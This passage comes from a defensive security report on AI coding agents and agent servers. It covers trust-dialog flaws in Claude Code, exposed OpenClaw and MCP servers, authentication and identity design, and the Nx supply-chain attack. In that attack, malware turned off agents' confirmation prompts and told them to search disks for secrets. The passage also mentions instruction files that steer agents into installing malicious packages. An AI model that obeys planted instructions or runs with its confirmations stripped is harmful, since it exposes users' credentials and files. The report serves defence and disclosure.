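The Hacker News (2026) downloaded two pre-release builds, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, from PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages, and found the unauthenticated handler in both. pepy.tech's *autogenstudio* page, which tracks downloads, dates the second build to 23 July 2025. Microsoft wrote that the vulnerable code was never in a release on PyPI, which is true of the stable release it inspected, 0.4.2.2, but not of these two builds.

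Ordinary installations were never exposed because they skip pre-releases. The people at risk had requested one of the two affected pre-releases or compiled the program from source before the fix. When The Hacker News checked, both pre-releases were still available, and PyPI had no fixed version.

### Settings that took effect before the developer agreed

Many coding agents read settings from the project folder so a team can share one setup. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, these settings can define hooks (commands that run automatically at certain moments) and name MCP servers to start. Anyone who can commit to the repository can change them, so Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several reports of folders that could cause harm before the developer had answered, or in ways not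 described in the question.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws that researchers at the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. One concerned the wording of a dialog, which said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". But once the developer accepted, Claude Code ran the repository's hooks without asking again. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

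Another flaw let a repository approve its own MCP servers. The researchers' test program started while the trust dialog was still on the screen. Anthropic fixed this in September. The last flaw could expose a developer's API key without running any code. A project setting could change where Claude Code sent its requests, and it sent some of them, with the key attached, before the developer had answered the trust dialog. An attacker could use a stolen key to open files that a team had stored in a shared workspace. Anthropic fixed this flaw in December.

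Routine checks could be enough to run a stranger's program. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry found that Claude Code ran Git, the version-control tool, at startup to learn about the project. Git reads settings from the repository, some of which name a program for Git to run. Anthropic first removed the Git command Nizry had reported, but Claude Code still ran others before the dialog, and one of those led to the same result. Older versions of Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors had very similar flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) entry describes a related case, in which Claude Code only checked the version number of Yarn, a package manager.

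The lasting fix was to make Claude Code wait until the developer accepts the dialog before it reads or acts on the project's settings, as Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains. This is more robust than removing risky commands one by one, as the Git case shows, but it can fail if Claude Code uses even one setting too early. In March 2026, OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* recorded that Claude Code had been taking its permission mode from the repository's settings before deciding whether to show the dialog. Anthropic advises developers of similar tools to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and listening on localhost like requests from the internet.

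#### What the developer agrees to

Asking for consent protects developers only if they understand what they are approving. The security company Adversa AI tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. All four could start a project's MCP servers as soon as the developer approved the project's folder, and made approval the default answer. On automated build machines, Claude Code skips the dialog because nobody is there to answer it.

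Trust dialogs differ between tools. According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, Gemini CLI lists the servers by name, so a careful reader can check them. An earlier Claude Code dialog warned that a project could run code through MCP and let developers trust the folder with MCP disabled. Versions from 2.1 onward ask whether the developer created the project or trusts it, and no longer offer that option.

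Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI continue to trust an approved folder after its files change. A developer who approves a project in January therefore also approves whatever a contributor adds in June. Mindgard reported this to the three vendors in February 2026, and they closed the reports on the grounds that the tools were working as intended.

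The vendors' position is reasonable, because developers who were prompted after every update would soon start approving without reading. But an agent could prompt less often by working like direnv, a tool that loads project settings into a developer's shell. direnv records a fingerprint of the approved settings file and asks again only if that file changes. An agent could do the same for hooks and MCP servers, which change much less often than source code. This would also be closer to the zero-trust rule that permission should not outlast the circumstances in which someone granted it.

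### Packages that use an agent already installed

A malicious program that can start an agent doesn't need to find a flaw in one. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with about six million installations a week, started agents on users' machines. According to *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the incident (Strumpflohner, 2025), attackers stole the team's token for publishing to npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. They used it to publish the malicious versions, which stayed up for four hours.

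The packages ran a script when a developer installed them. It collected environment variables and access tokens, then looked for command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it told the agent to search the disk for sensitive files, with the agent's confirmation prompts turned off. The script then uploaded the results to public repositories under the victim's own GitHub account.

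An identity check on the caller would not have helped here, because the script ran as the developer and started the developer's copy of the agent with the developer's login to the model provider.

Wiz, a cloud security company, measured how well this worked in *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. More than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and Wiz obtained data on over a thousand of these cases. About half of the victims had at least one of the AI tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default restriction to the project folder blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own directory. Overall, the agents helped steal files in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 leaked files contained fewer than 100 unique working secrets.

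Most of the harm came from the ordinary part of the script, which read tokens that any program running under the account could read. The attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. The figures for the agents are for 2025 models. Newer models might search better or refuse more often, but neither change would affect who can start the agents.

The Nx team recognised that the packages were fake because they lacked a provenance signature, which links a package to the system that built it. But npm lets people install unsigned packages. In zero-trust terms, no enforcement point acted on the missing signature. The team has since replaced its long-lived publishing token with credentials tied to its build system, and now requires a person to approve each release with a second authentication factor.

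#### Agent settings as a hiding place

In 2026, attackers began using agents' settings to keep malware running. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes a worm that steals credentials and then adds a hook to the project's Claude Code settings. The hook runs the worm's code again at the start of every session, so removing the infected package is not enough to stop it. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* reports that another worm, Miasma, planted the same program in the settings of seven tools, including Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor.

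State-backed groups may be doing this too. According to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route*, Google reported in November 2026 that a suspected North Korean group had altered developer settings to install a backdoor at cryptocurrency firms.

Attackers can get into a computer through an agent's own extensions. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026, the marketplace run by Cursor, an AI code editor, offered a tampered Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. The copies on Anthropic's official channels were unaffected. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the tampered extension gathered information about the computer and tried to open a tunnel through which the attackers could connect to it.

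Some attacks need only text. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security described an instruction file in a Downloads folder designed to get Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a malicious package. Skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task, may contain harmful programs or harmful instructions. Anthropic notes that the usual software checks, such as pinning versions and reviewing source code, address harmful programs but miss prompt injection, the risk from harmful instructions.

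### How a server can tell local callers apart

Operating systems offer several better ways to identify a caller than by its network address. These methods differ mainly in whether they can distinguish between programs running under the same account.

With MCP's stdio transport, the client starts the server as a child process and communicates with it through a pipe. This leaves no port for a web page or another program to connect to, but it does not stop an attacker from choosing which program the client starts. In AutoJack, the attacker chose the command that AutoGen Studio ran to start what it treated as a stdio server. A repository that approves its own MCP servers exploits the same gap. Malware can also start its own copy of a server and use any tokens that server reads from disk.

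On macOS and Linux, an agent server can use a Unix domain socket, which works like a network connection but has a location in the file system, so file permissions can limit which accounts may connect. The server can also get the caller's account and process number from the operating system, and the caller cannot forge them. Named pipes on Windows offer something similar. A web page cannot open either kind of connection directly. The account is reliable evidence, but it is the same for everything the developer runs. The process number is more specific but less reliable, because the system can reuse it after the process exits.

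A server can require a **per-session token**, a random secret that it creates at startup, gives to the intended client and discards when the session ends. Jupyter, a tool for running code in a browser, has protected its local server this way for years. The token works over ordinary HTTP, so it suits a gateway with a control page. A stolen token works only until the session ends, and the server can restrict what each token permits. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, the user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, and the agent's virtual machine receives a more limited session token that can expire or be revoked separately. A program that can read the token during the session can still use it.

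**A signed-application check** is the only one of the five checks that tries to identify the connecting program itself, so it can refuse unknown malware running under the developer's account. On macOS, a service can require that the program carry a particular developer's signature. On Windows, a service can look up the caller's executable and check its signature. Linux desktops have no common equivalent.

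Checking a program's signature has large gaps in practice, however. Many agents and tools run inside Python or Node.js, where the signature identifies the interpreter, not the script. An editor extension usually runs inside the editor's own processes, so a server that trusts Cursor would also trust the tampered extension from October. The Nx malware would also have passed the check, because it launched genuine copies of the agents.

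If the agent runs under its own user account, file permissions can keep it away from the developer's credentials and browser data. Microsoft recommends a separate account, a container or a virtual machine for agents that browse the web. A separate account protects only files with restrictive permissions, and on many systems other accounts can read new files unless the user or an enclosing folder prevents it. Accounts on the same machine also share a loopback address, so moving only the browsing agent to another account would not have stopped AutoJack. The agent could still have connected to AutoGen Studio, which would have started the program under the developer's account.

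| Check | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Pipe to a child process | Web pages and other programs that try to connect | Malware that starts its own copy of the server, or changes which program the agent starts |
| Socket with caller identity | Web pages; programs under other accounts | Other programs under the same account |
| Per-session token | Any caller without the token | A program that can read the token from a file, the environment or memory |
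| Signed-application check | Unknown programs that connect directly | Scripts in an approved interpreter, extensions in an approved editor, and malware that launches an approved client |
| Separate user account | Reading the other account's private files | Connections over loopback; harmful files in shared folders |

These checks work best together. On the example laptop, the MCP server could use stdio and the gateway could require a random token. Neither change would stop a malicious package that the developer installs, because the package would run as the developer and could read the gateway's token or start the coding agent.

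If the coding agent ran under its own account, a malicious package it installed, like the compromised Nx versions, could reach the project and the agent's own tokens, but not the developer's cloud credentials or browser logins. The developer would have to manage some awkward file ownership between the two accounts. They would also have to test the project under the agent's account, because running it under their own would give any malicious code in it access to everything the separate account was meant to protect.

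## Does a private or mesh network make an agent server safe to leave open?

A private network does not make an open agent server safe, although it greatly reduces how many people can try to use it. A mesh network such as Tailscale checks which device is connecting, and sometimes whose device it is, but not which program on that device sent the request or why. An agent server that relies on the mesh alone therefore accepts requests from any program on any device that the mesh lets through.

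### Agent servers on the public internet

Many people want to reach their agent from a phone or a second computer, which a server on localhost does not allow. In January 2026, some OpenClaw users put the gateway on the public internet for this reason. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, reports that a security researcher identified hundreds of exposed control pages on 25 January. The researcher could read the credentials of connected applications from the gateway's configuration, and also gained full control of the agent's container by typing requests into the chat page.

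*OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys found them by the titles of their control pages. "Exposed" here means that anyone could reach the login, though most instances still required a token to get in. For *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security company Bitsight, Cruz scanned the whole internet once a day for gateways on the default port and found more than 30,000 over 13 days. That total includes servers that had already gone offline and excludes gateways on other ports.

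A login didn't guarantee much either, since Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted a single letter as a token. Releases under the project's earlier names could run without any authentication, and people were still installing one of them after the project became OpenClaw. Attackers were also quick to look for exposed gateways. Cruz quotes the operator of a decoy gateway whose first visitors arrived within minutes.

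MCP servers have a similar problem. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 7,973 live servers among 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected systems. About 41% of the live servers offered their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

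In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) reports that a much higher share, 91.8% of 414 public MCP servers, lacked OAuth in July 2026. This overstates how many were open, because a server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key, and Padilla's tests left out servers that refused the opening exchange for lack of credentials. The one scan that counted servers whose tools needed no credential found 106 out of 464, or 23%. Three days later, 41.6% of the 464 had disappeared. Padilla blames hasty deployment, but hosting services that suspend idle programs might produce the same pattern.

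People also expose the models themselves. Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own hardware, listens on localhost by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys that The Hacker News (2026) covered in January, counted 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. Almost half advertised "tool calling", in which the model outputs a request for a tool and the program that called the model normally runs it. Advertising tool calling therefore doesn't mean that a host would run a stranger's commands.

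| Scan | What it counted | When | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | OpenClaw control pages, by title | 31 January 2026 | 21,639 | Most required a token; the search used only the project's two earlier names |
| Cruz | OpenClaw gateways on the default port | 27 January to 8 February 2026 | More than 30,000 | Running total; misses other ports |
| Zhou and colleagues | Live remote MCP servers | Published May 2026 | 7,973, of which 3,233 had no authentication | Covers only what two search engines had indexed; 1 false positive in a sample of 100 |
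| Padilla | Live remote MCP servers | 15 to 24 July 2026 | 640, of which 414 had a full test | Favours servers that answer without credentials |
| SentinelLABS | Ollama hosts | 293 days | 175,108 | Running total; 36% appeared only once, and about 23,000 were persistent |

None of these figures is a usable estimate of how many agent servers are open today. ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities*, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw, lists counts for late January and early February that range from Censys's 21,639 to more than 135,000, depending on the firm and its method. The scans also miss servers on private networks, where owners have even less reason to set a password.

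### What a mesh network verifies

Tailscale builds on WireGuard, an open-source protocol for encrypted tunnels between devices. Each device has a private key and a list of peers, with each peer's public key and the network addresses it may use. When a packet arrives, WireGuard decrypts it and confirms which peer's key protected it. It then drops the packet if the source address inside is not listed for that peer.

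A mesh address is much better evidence of a packet's origin than an ordinary network address, because an administrator can be confident that the packet came from the device that holds the matching key. But the key belongs to a network interface that every program on the device normally shares, so the developer's browser, a malicious package and a hijacked agent all send packets with the same proof of origin.

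Plain WireGuard also doesn't identify users, and it leaves key distribution to other software. Tailscale distributes the keys, links each device to the person who signed in on it or to a label such as "database", and sends every device the network's access rules. Each device then applies the rules to its own incoming connections, which makes it what NIST calls the policy enforcement point for the servers that run on it.

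These rules can be precise, but a new network starts with a policy that lets every device connect to every other, according to Tailscale's *Manage permissions using ACLs*. The documentation describes the system as "deny-by-default", which is accurate once an administrator has replaced the initial policy with narrower rules. An administrator who deletes the access rules section, perhaps expecting to block everything, restores the permissive policy.

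### One compromised laptop on the mesh

Suppose ten developers each have the example laptop. Each has made the gateway and the MCP server reachable over the mesh without authentication, to use them from other devices. One developer then installs a malicious package.

Under the initial policy, the package can contact 18 agent servers on the other nine laptops, along with the team's test servers and databases. It can use nine gateways to make agents read their owners' files. None of the other nine developers installed anything harmful, and every request comes from a properly enrolled device.

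Tailscale's *Grant examples* includes a rule that lets people connect only to their own devices. With this rule, the package cannot reach any of the 18 servers, while each developer can still use their own gateway from their own phone. The rule also cuts everyone off from shared machines, so the team has to add a rule for each service it shares. For example, the team might replace its ten issue-tracker servers with one on a shared machine and let developers connect to that machine on a single port. The package could still misuse the issue tracker under the compromised developer's identity, but it could not reach a database on another port of the same machine.

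Tailscale can also make access depend on the state of the device, such as its operating system version. Like BeyondCorp's device checks, this helps against neglected machines but not against a hijacked agent. According to Tailscale's *Syntax reference for the tailnet policy file*, a rule can also combine access to a port with permissions inside the application, such as which files a group may edit. For an agent server, such a rule could let colleagues read issues but not delete them, provided that the server supports and enforces the permission.

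None of these rules distinguishes the coding agent from the developer, because both use the laptop's key. One remedy is to give the agent its own mesh identity by running it in a container. WireGuard can be the container's only network connection, so everything inside has to use the tunnel. The mesh then treats the container as a separate device, and a rule can let the agent reach a test server while the production database remains open only to the developer's laptop. This requires enrolling a device for each agent and maintaining more rules.

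OpenClaw's developers have gone back and forth on whether a private network can replace a password. They removed the gateway's option to run without authentication, according to January 2026 release notes that Cruz quotes. OpenClaw's current documentation page, *Tailscale*, lists the option again, described as "Private ingress only". On a mesh that still has the initial policy, running without authentication would give every program on every enrolled device access to the gateway.

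### When a proxy makes remote callers look local

A reverse proxy accepts requests on behalf of another server and passes them on. Many people run one to add encryption or to publish a service that listens only on localhost. When the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, a remote caller connects to the proxy, which opens a second connection to the gateway over loopback. That second connection has a loopback source address whether the caller is the developer or a stranger.

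This mattered in early 2026 because OpenClaw applied looser rules to local callers. When users found that the control page would not work from a remote address, the two workarounds Cruz saw most often were a proxy and a setting that turned off the check on the caller's device. Tenable, a security company, reports that outsiders could bypass the login when the gateway ran behind a common proxy such as nginx, because of how the gateway handled localhost connections.

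According to ClawDocs, the fix was for users to declare the proxy's address in the gateway's settings. The gateway can then recognise requests that came through the proxy and read the original caller's address from a header the proxy adds. However, a proxy on the same machine connects from localhost, and OpenClaw's documentation now warns that declaring localhost means trusting every local program to report where a request came from. It advises users to keep a token or password unless they trust every process on the machine equally.

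### Identity passed in a header

Some proxies also identify the user. Like the access proxy in Google's BeyondCorp, they require people to sign in, then forward each request with a header that names the user. OpenClaw supports this through its "trusted-proxy" mode, in which the gateway leaves authentication to the proxy.

In March 2026, OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-32302, a flaw in this mode. The gateway normally checked the Origin header on WebSocket connections from browsers, but it skipped the check if a request carried the proxy's headers. If a developer who had signed in to the proxy opened a hostile page, the page could connect through the proxy, which would recognise the developer's browser and add the developer's identity. The gateway would then give the page a session with the developer's privileges. In a confirmed test, a page from an untrusted site obtained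 administrator access and read the gateway's configuration.

The proxy correctly identified whose browser had sent the request, but neither the proxy nor the gateway checked which website had caused the browser to send it. This made the proxy a confused deputy. Moving the proxy onto a mesh would not have solved the problem, because the developer's browser would have been on the mesh too.

Version 2026.3.11 checks the origin of every WebSocket connection from a browser, whether or not it came through a proxy. The gateway's ordinary HTTP endpoints had a similar gap in the same mode, which OSV's *CVE-2026-41347* rates as low severity. The developers fixed it in version 2026.3.31.

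A caller that can reach the gateway directly can write the identity header itself, so it may not need to get a false identity past the proxy. OSV's *CVE-2026-53832* (2026) records that, before version 2026.5.18, other programs on the gateway's machine could forge the header and assume an operator's identity. GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026) limits the flaw to setups where the proxy and the gateway share a machine.

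According to OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth*, the gateway now refuses identity headers from loopback by default, and from any other address that belongs to its own machine. Users must still set up a firewall that makes the proxy the only path to the gateway, and ensure that the proxy overwrites any identity header a caller supplies. OpenClaw's security audit marks trusted-proxy mode as critical even when it is set up correctly, to remind users how much depends on the proxy.

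Verifying a user's identity also does not limit what that user may do once admitted. In trusted-proxy mode, a request to the ordinary HTTP interface receives full operator permissions, including administration, unless it specifies narrower ones. A company that verifies every employee at the proxy could therefore still give all of them control of the agent, unless it also restricts the list of permitted users.

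When Tailscale's Serve feature forwards a request from the mesh to OpenClaw's gateway over localhost, it adds a header containing the user's login name. The gateway looks up the owner of the caller's mesh address through the Tailscale software on its own machine, and accepts the name only if the two match. It does this only on a separate port reserved for Serve, so a request to the ordinary port cannot use these headers to log in.

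Even so, the documentation warns that this tokenless login assumes a trusted machine, and it tells users to require a token or password if untrusted code may run there. That warning applies to a laptop on which a developer installs packages and an agent runs commands.

### When the agent server makes the request

Rules about who may contact an agent server do not limit what the server itself contacts. If an outsider can get the server to connect to an internal address, the request comes from a machine the network already trusts. Security researchers call this server-side request forgery. It is another case of the confused deputy, in which the server misuses the access that its position on the network gives it.

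In OpenClaw's CVE-2026-26322, for example, one of the agent's tools accepted a gateway address without checking that it belonged to a gateway. OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026) explains that a caller could direct the connection to other services on localhost, to machines on the private network, or to a cloud metadata address. Programs on a cloud server use that address to get information about the server, which can include temporary credentials.

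OSV's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 7.6 out of 10, but its usual effect was modest. Triggering it required access to the tool, which in a typical setup only authenticated operators and trusted automation had. Most attempts ended in an error or a timeout. A caller who could see the result might learn which internal addresses responded, and could go further only if the target also used WebSockets. An outsider might be able to use prompt injection to make an agent call the tool, so limiting access to trusted automation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

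The fix, in version 2026.2.14, allows only the gateway's own port on localhost and the remote gateway the user has configured. Such a short list works because the tool has few legitimate uses. OpenClaw's image tool could also be made to contact internal addresses, according to GitLab's *GHSA-56f2-hvwg-5743* (2026). That tool fetches pictures from the web, so its permitted sites can't all be listed. It has to refuse internal destinations instead, and it must check the address it actually connects to, because DNS rebinding can change the address a name resolves to. Padilla's tests flagged server-side request forgery on 29 of the 414 public MCP servers, or 7%.

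The coding agent on the example laptop needs no such flaw, because it can run a command that contacts any address the laptop can reach. Fixing individual tools does not prevent this. A mesh rule can limit which addresses the agent reaches if the agent has its own mesh identity, but only for destinations on the mesh. Tailscale's rules do not affect traffic on the local network, such as a request to an office printer, and connections to localhost never enter the mesh.

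### What network controls still contribute

A mesh is a kind of VPN, or private encrypted network. Cruz calls a VPN clearly the safest way to reach OpenClaw remotely, and the recommendation is sound. A gateway with a one-letter token is open to anyone who scans the internet, but on a mesh, only people and programs on a limited set of devices could attack it. A private network would also have kept strangers out of the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found, even without the authentication its owner had forgotten to add.

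Network limits also help after a flaw is discovered but before it is fixed. The advisory for CVE-2026-32302 recommended that people who could not immediately install the fix restrict which sites and browsers could reach the proxy. A company with per-service mesh rules could block access to a vulnerable agent server while waiting for an update, without changing the software on every laptop.

Zero trust itself depends partly on network controls. If a firewall rule leaves a second path to the gateway, callers can bypass the proxy and its checks. The firewall can leave identifying callers to the proxy, as long as it blocks every other path to the gateway.

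Authentication on the server provides the same kind of backup when a network control fails. Tailscale's Funnel feature publishes a service from the mesh on the public internet, so one settings change can make a private gateway public. A server that relied on the mesh alone would then have no check on who connects. OpenClaw won't start its own Funnel mode unless the gateway uses password authentication.

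## How should an agent prove who it is and for whom it acts?

An agent should have its own identity, and each request should also carry proof that a particular person or service delegated the work to it. Many agents on laptops have neither. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, people commonly give agents access by handing over their own logins. Like the mesh network, the code host, the issue tracker and the cloud console then cannot distinguish the coding agent from the developer.

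### The user's identity or a separate one

A principal is an identity to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. An agent that inherits the developer's identity is not a separate principal, because other systems identify it as the developer.

Inheritance is easy to set up and works with every service the developer already uses. Nobody has to create an account for the agent or decide what it may do, and the agent can't reach anything the developer can't. Inheritance also fits the view that developers are responsible for what their agents do. A developer who uses a script to delete files is responsible for the deletion, and a coding agent is arguably another such tool.

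That argument is weaker for a tool that chooses its own actions. NIST warns that agents running with a user's authorisation undermine non-repudiation, the ability to show that someone did what the record attributes to them. If the agent misbehaves, the company can stop it only by revoking credentials the developer also needs. The developer's permissions are also usually far broader than the agent's work requires.

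An agent with its own identity can have its own log entries and narrower permissions than the developer, and the company can revoke its access without affecting the developer's. It can also work overnight, when nobody is signed in. NIST favours giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

An agent with its own identity may have more access than the person giving it orders. Suppose a company's support agent can read all customer records, and an intern who isn't allowed to read any of them asks the agent for a summary. If the records system checks only the agent's identity, the intern gets the summary, which is an example of the confused deputy problem.

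A system can avoid both problems by checking the user and the agent together. It should allow an action only if the user may take it, the agent may take it, and the task needs it. For example, if a developer may write to 40 repositories, the company lets coding agents write to 12 of them, and today's task concerns one of the 12, the agent may write only to that one. The task's needs are the hardest of the three to define.

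Even this rule has a gap, because an agent can combine individually harmless records into something sensitive. Booth and colleagues asked how to judge the sensitivity of the aggregated data and whether the user may see the combined answer.

Anthropic suggests that agents may eventually combine access inherited from the user with a separate identity. Claude Cowork's limited session token does this, because its access comes from the user but revoking it leaves the user's own credentials intact. Each Cowork session in the cloud also holds only short-lived credentials for that session, according to Anthropic.

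### What an OAuth token limits

OAuth lets a program use a service without receiving the user's password. The Agentic AI Foundation explains the roles using the example of a desktop assistant that reads documents from a file store. The assistant is the client, the program requesting access. The MCP server that provides access to the documents is the resource server, which checks tokens. An authorisation server issues the tokens, and may belong to the file store or to the user's employer.

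An access token can limit access in three ways:

- Its audience is the service it is meant for. The issue tracker should refuse a token meant for the code host.
- Its scope is the set of permissions it carries, such as reading files but not changing them.
- Its lifetime is how long it works before the client needs a new one.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. NIST therefore stresses that they don't prove identity, and neither do static API keys. One remedy is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension that ties a token to a private key. The client signs each request with the key, so a thief who finds only the token in a log file cannot use it.

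An access token that lasts ten minutes gives little protection if a long-lived refresh token is stored in the same file, because a client can exchange the refresh token for new access tokens without asking the user again. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires authorisation servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for public clients, which are programs that cannot keep a secret of their own. Desktop agents are usually public clients. Replacement helps expose theft, because the server can notice when someone presents a refresh token that another program has already used.

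### How MCP authorises a client

The current MCP rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), apply OAuth to servers that use HTTP. When an agent connects to a protected server for the first time, the process runs as follows:

1. The client contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses the request and tells the client where to find its authorisation details. It should also list the scopes the request needs.
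2. The client reads the details, chooses an authorisation server and records which one it chose.
3. The client opens the user's browser at the authorisation server. The request names the MCP server that the token is for and includes a fingerprint of a secret the client has just created.
4. The user signs in and approves the request. The browser then brings a one-time code back to the client.
5. The client compares the sender's identity, if the response includes it, with its record from step 2. It then exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. A program that intercepted only the code could not do this.
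6. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks that the token is valid and meant for it.

The comparison in step 5 matters because an agent may deal with many authorisation servers, and a malicious one could try to trick the client into sending it a code that an honest one had issued. Authorisation servers don't yet have to include their identity in the response, but the maintainers expect to require it in a future revision.

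Checking the token on every request fits zero trust well, but authorisation is optional in MCP, and servers that use stdio are supposed to take credentials from their environment instead. On the example laptop, switching the issue-tracker server to stdio would close its port, but MCP's authorisation rules would no longer cover it. Its credential might then be a year-old API key, unless the developer arranged for a short-lived one.

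Permissions can also build up during a long task. If a token lacks a scope, the server should refuse the request and list the scopes required. The client then requests a new token that combines those scopes with the ones it requested earlier. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision clarified this rule with long-running agents in mind. The rule prevents an agent from losing a permission partway through its work, but it may also let the agent keep write access for the rest of the day after needing it for only a minute.

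#### Why a server must not pass on a token

The MCP server on the example laptop needs access to the issue tracker. MCP requires the server to reject any token that was not issued for it and to use a separate token for the tracker. These rules forbid a design in which the coding agent sends the server a token meant for the tracker and the server forwards it.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. A client with a token for the tracker could call the tracker directly, bypassing any limits or checks in the MCP server. The MCP server might be unable to read the token, and so unable to tell its clients apart. The tracker's logs could show an identity other than that of the server that sent the request, which would complicate an investigation.

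Sharing one token across several services would also make theft more damaging, because an attacker who compromises one service could use the tokens it receives to enter the others. With separate tokens, an attacker who steals the agent's token for the MCP server can misuse that server until the token expires, but cannot use it to access the tracker.

However, if the MCP server uses one separate token of its own for everyone, the tracker can no longer identify which developer or agent is behind a request. The MCP server has to enforce every user's permissions itself, and one mistake would make it a confused deputy.

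### Tokens that record both the user and the agent

OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, provides a way to keep this information. A program sends the authorisation server the user's token and a second token that identifies the program. The server returns a new token for the next service, with the user as the "subject" and the program as the "actor". The tracker can then check the permissions of both and record that the coding agent acted for the developer.

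The standard also allows an exchange that leaves out the actor, which it calls impersonation, so a company that wants a record of the agent has to require that tokens name the actor. If a planning agent delegates work to a coding agent, the token can list both, but services must base access decisions only on the user and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information. NIST's post mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to carry more context along such a chain and reduce the permissions at each step.

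#### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra is Microsoft's identity service for organisations. According to Microsoft, each agent in Entra's Agent ID system has an "agent identity", which can hold permissions but has no credentials of its own. The credentials belong to a "blueprint", the template from which an organisation creates agent identities.

An agent that works on its own gets a token with the agent identity as its subject. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes a token exchange for an agent that works for a signed-in user. A client application obtains the user's token and passes it to the agent, which exchanges it for a token that lets it act on the user's behalf, within the agent's assigned permissions and with the user's consent. Microsoft Entra can therefore treat the same agent as a separate principal when it runs a nightly job and as a user's delegate when it answers that user's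 question.

Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, handles this exchange automatically. Microsoft says the platform presents the blueprint's credentials to Entra and obtains a token for each tool the agent calls, so developers don't handle tokens themselves. This removes a common reason for keeping keys in configuration files.

Compass Security (2026), a security firm that examined the system, points out that stolen blueprint credentials may affect every agent identity under that blueprint. A company with 200 coding agents on one blueprint could lose control of all 200 at once. Giving each team its own blueprint would reduce the damage but would also mean more credentials to manage.

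Separate identities help investigators only if the logs preserve them. Microsoft acknowledges that the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface to much of its cloud data, don't label agents. They record an agent identity as an application and an agent with its own user account as a user. An investigator has to combine these logs with sign-in records to find out which entries came from agents.

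#### Approval by the employer

Employees who use many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can face a consent screen for each one. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization moves the decision about access to the company's identity provider, the service where employees sign in. The MCP project describes the extension as stable and names Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among its adopters.

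Atlassian, which makes workplace software, is testing the extension in a private beta. An administrator approves a client such as Claude, and the identity provider issues a signed statement when an employee logs in. Atlassian checks the statement and then issues its own token with limited scope, so the statement never serves as a token for the tools. Employees no longer see a separate Atlassian consent screen, which should reduce careless approvals, but an administrator who approves overly broad access does so for everyone.

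### Workload identity with SPIFFE

An agent has to prove its own identity before a token can name it as the actor. Ordinary services in large computing systems, called workloads, also have to prove their identities. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving workloads cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE and SPIRE as one way to identify agents.

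With SPIRE, a program doesn't need a stored password to get its identity:

1. An administrator registers a name for the workload and the evidence that should identify it, such as its user account, its executable file or its container.
2. A SPIRE process on each machine proves that machine's identity to a central server.
3. When the workload starts, it asks the local SPIRE process for an identity.
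4. The local process asks the operating system which program is calling and compares the evidence with the registration.
5. If they match, the workload receives a short-lived certificate or token containing its name. SPIRE renews it automatically.

SPIFFE identifies the program but not the person it works for, so an agent also needs something like an OAuth token to show who delegated the task.

Specialists differ on how long an agent's identity should last. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) argues for a short-lived identity for each agent, tied to evidence such as the signatures on its code and model. SpruceID, an identity company, told NIST that the identity should persist, anchored to the agent's hardware, software and owner, while its permissions last only for the task. These goals are compatible if the agent keeps its name but changes its key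 often, and SPIFFE can replace the key every hour. The stable name helps investigators even years later, while the frequent changes limit how long a thief can use a stolen key.

### An example: opening a pull request

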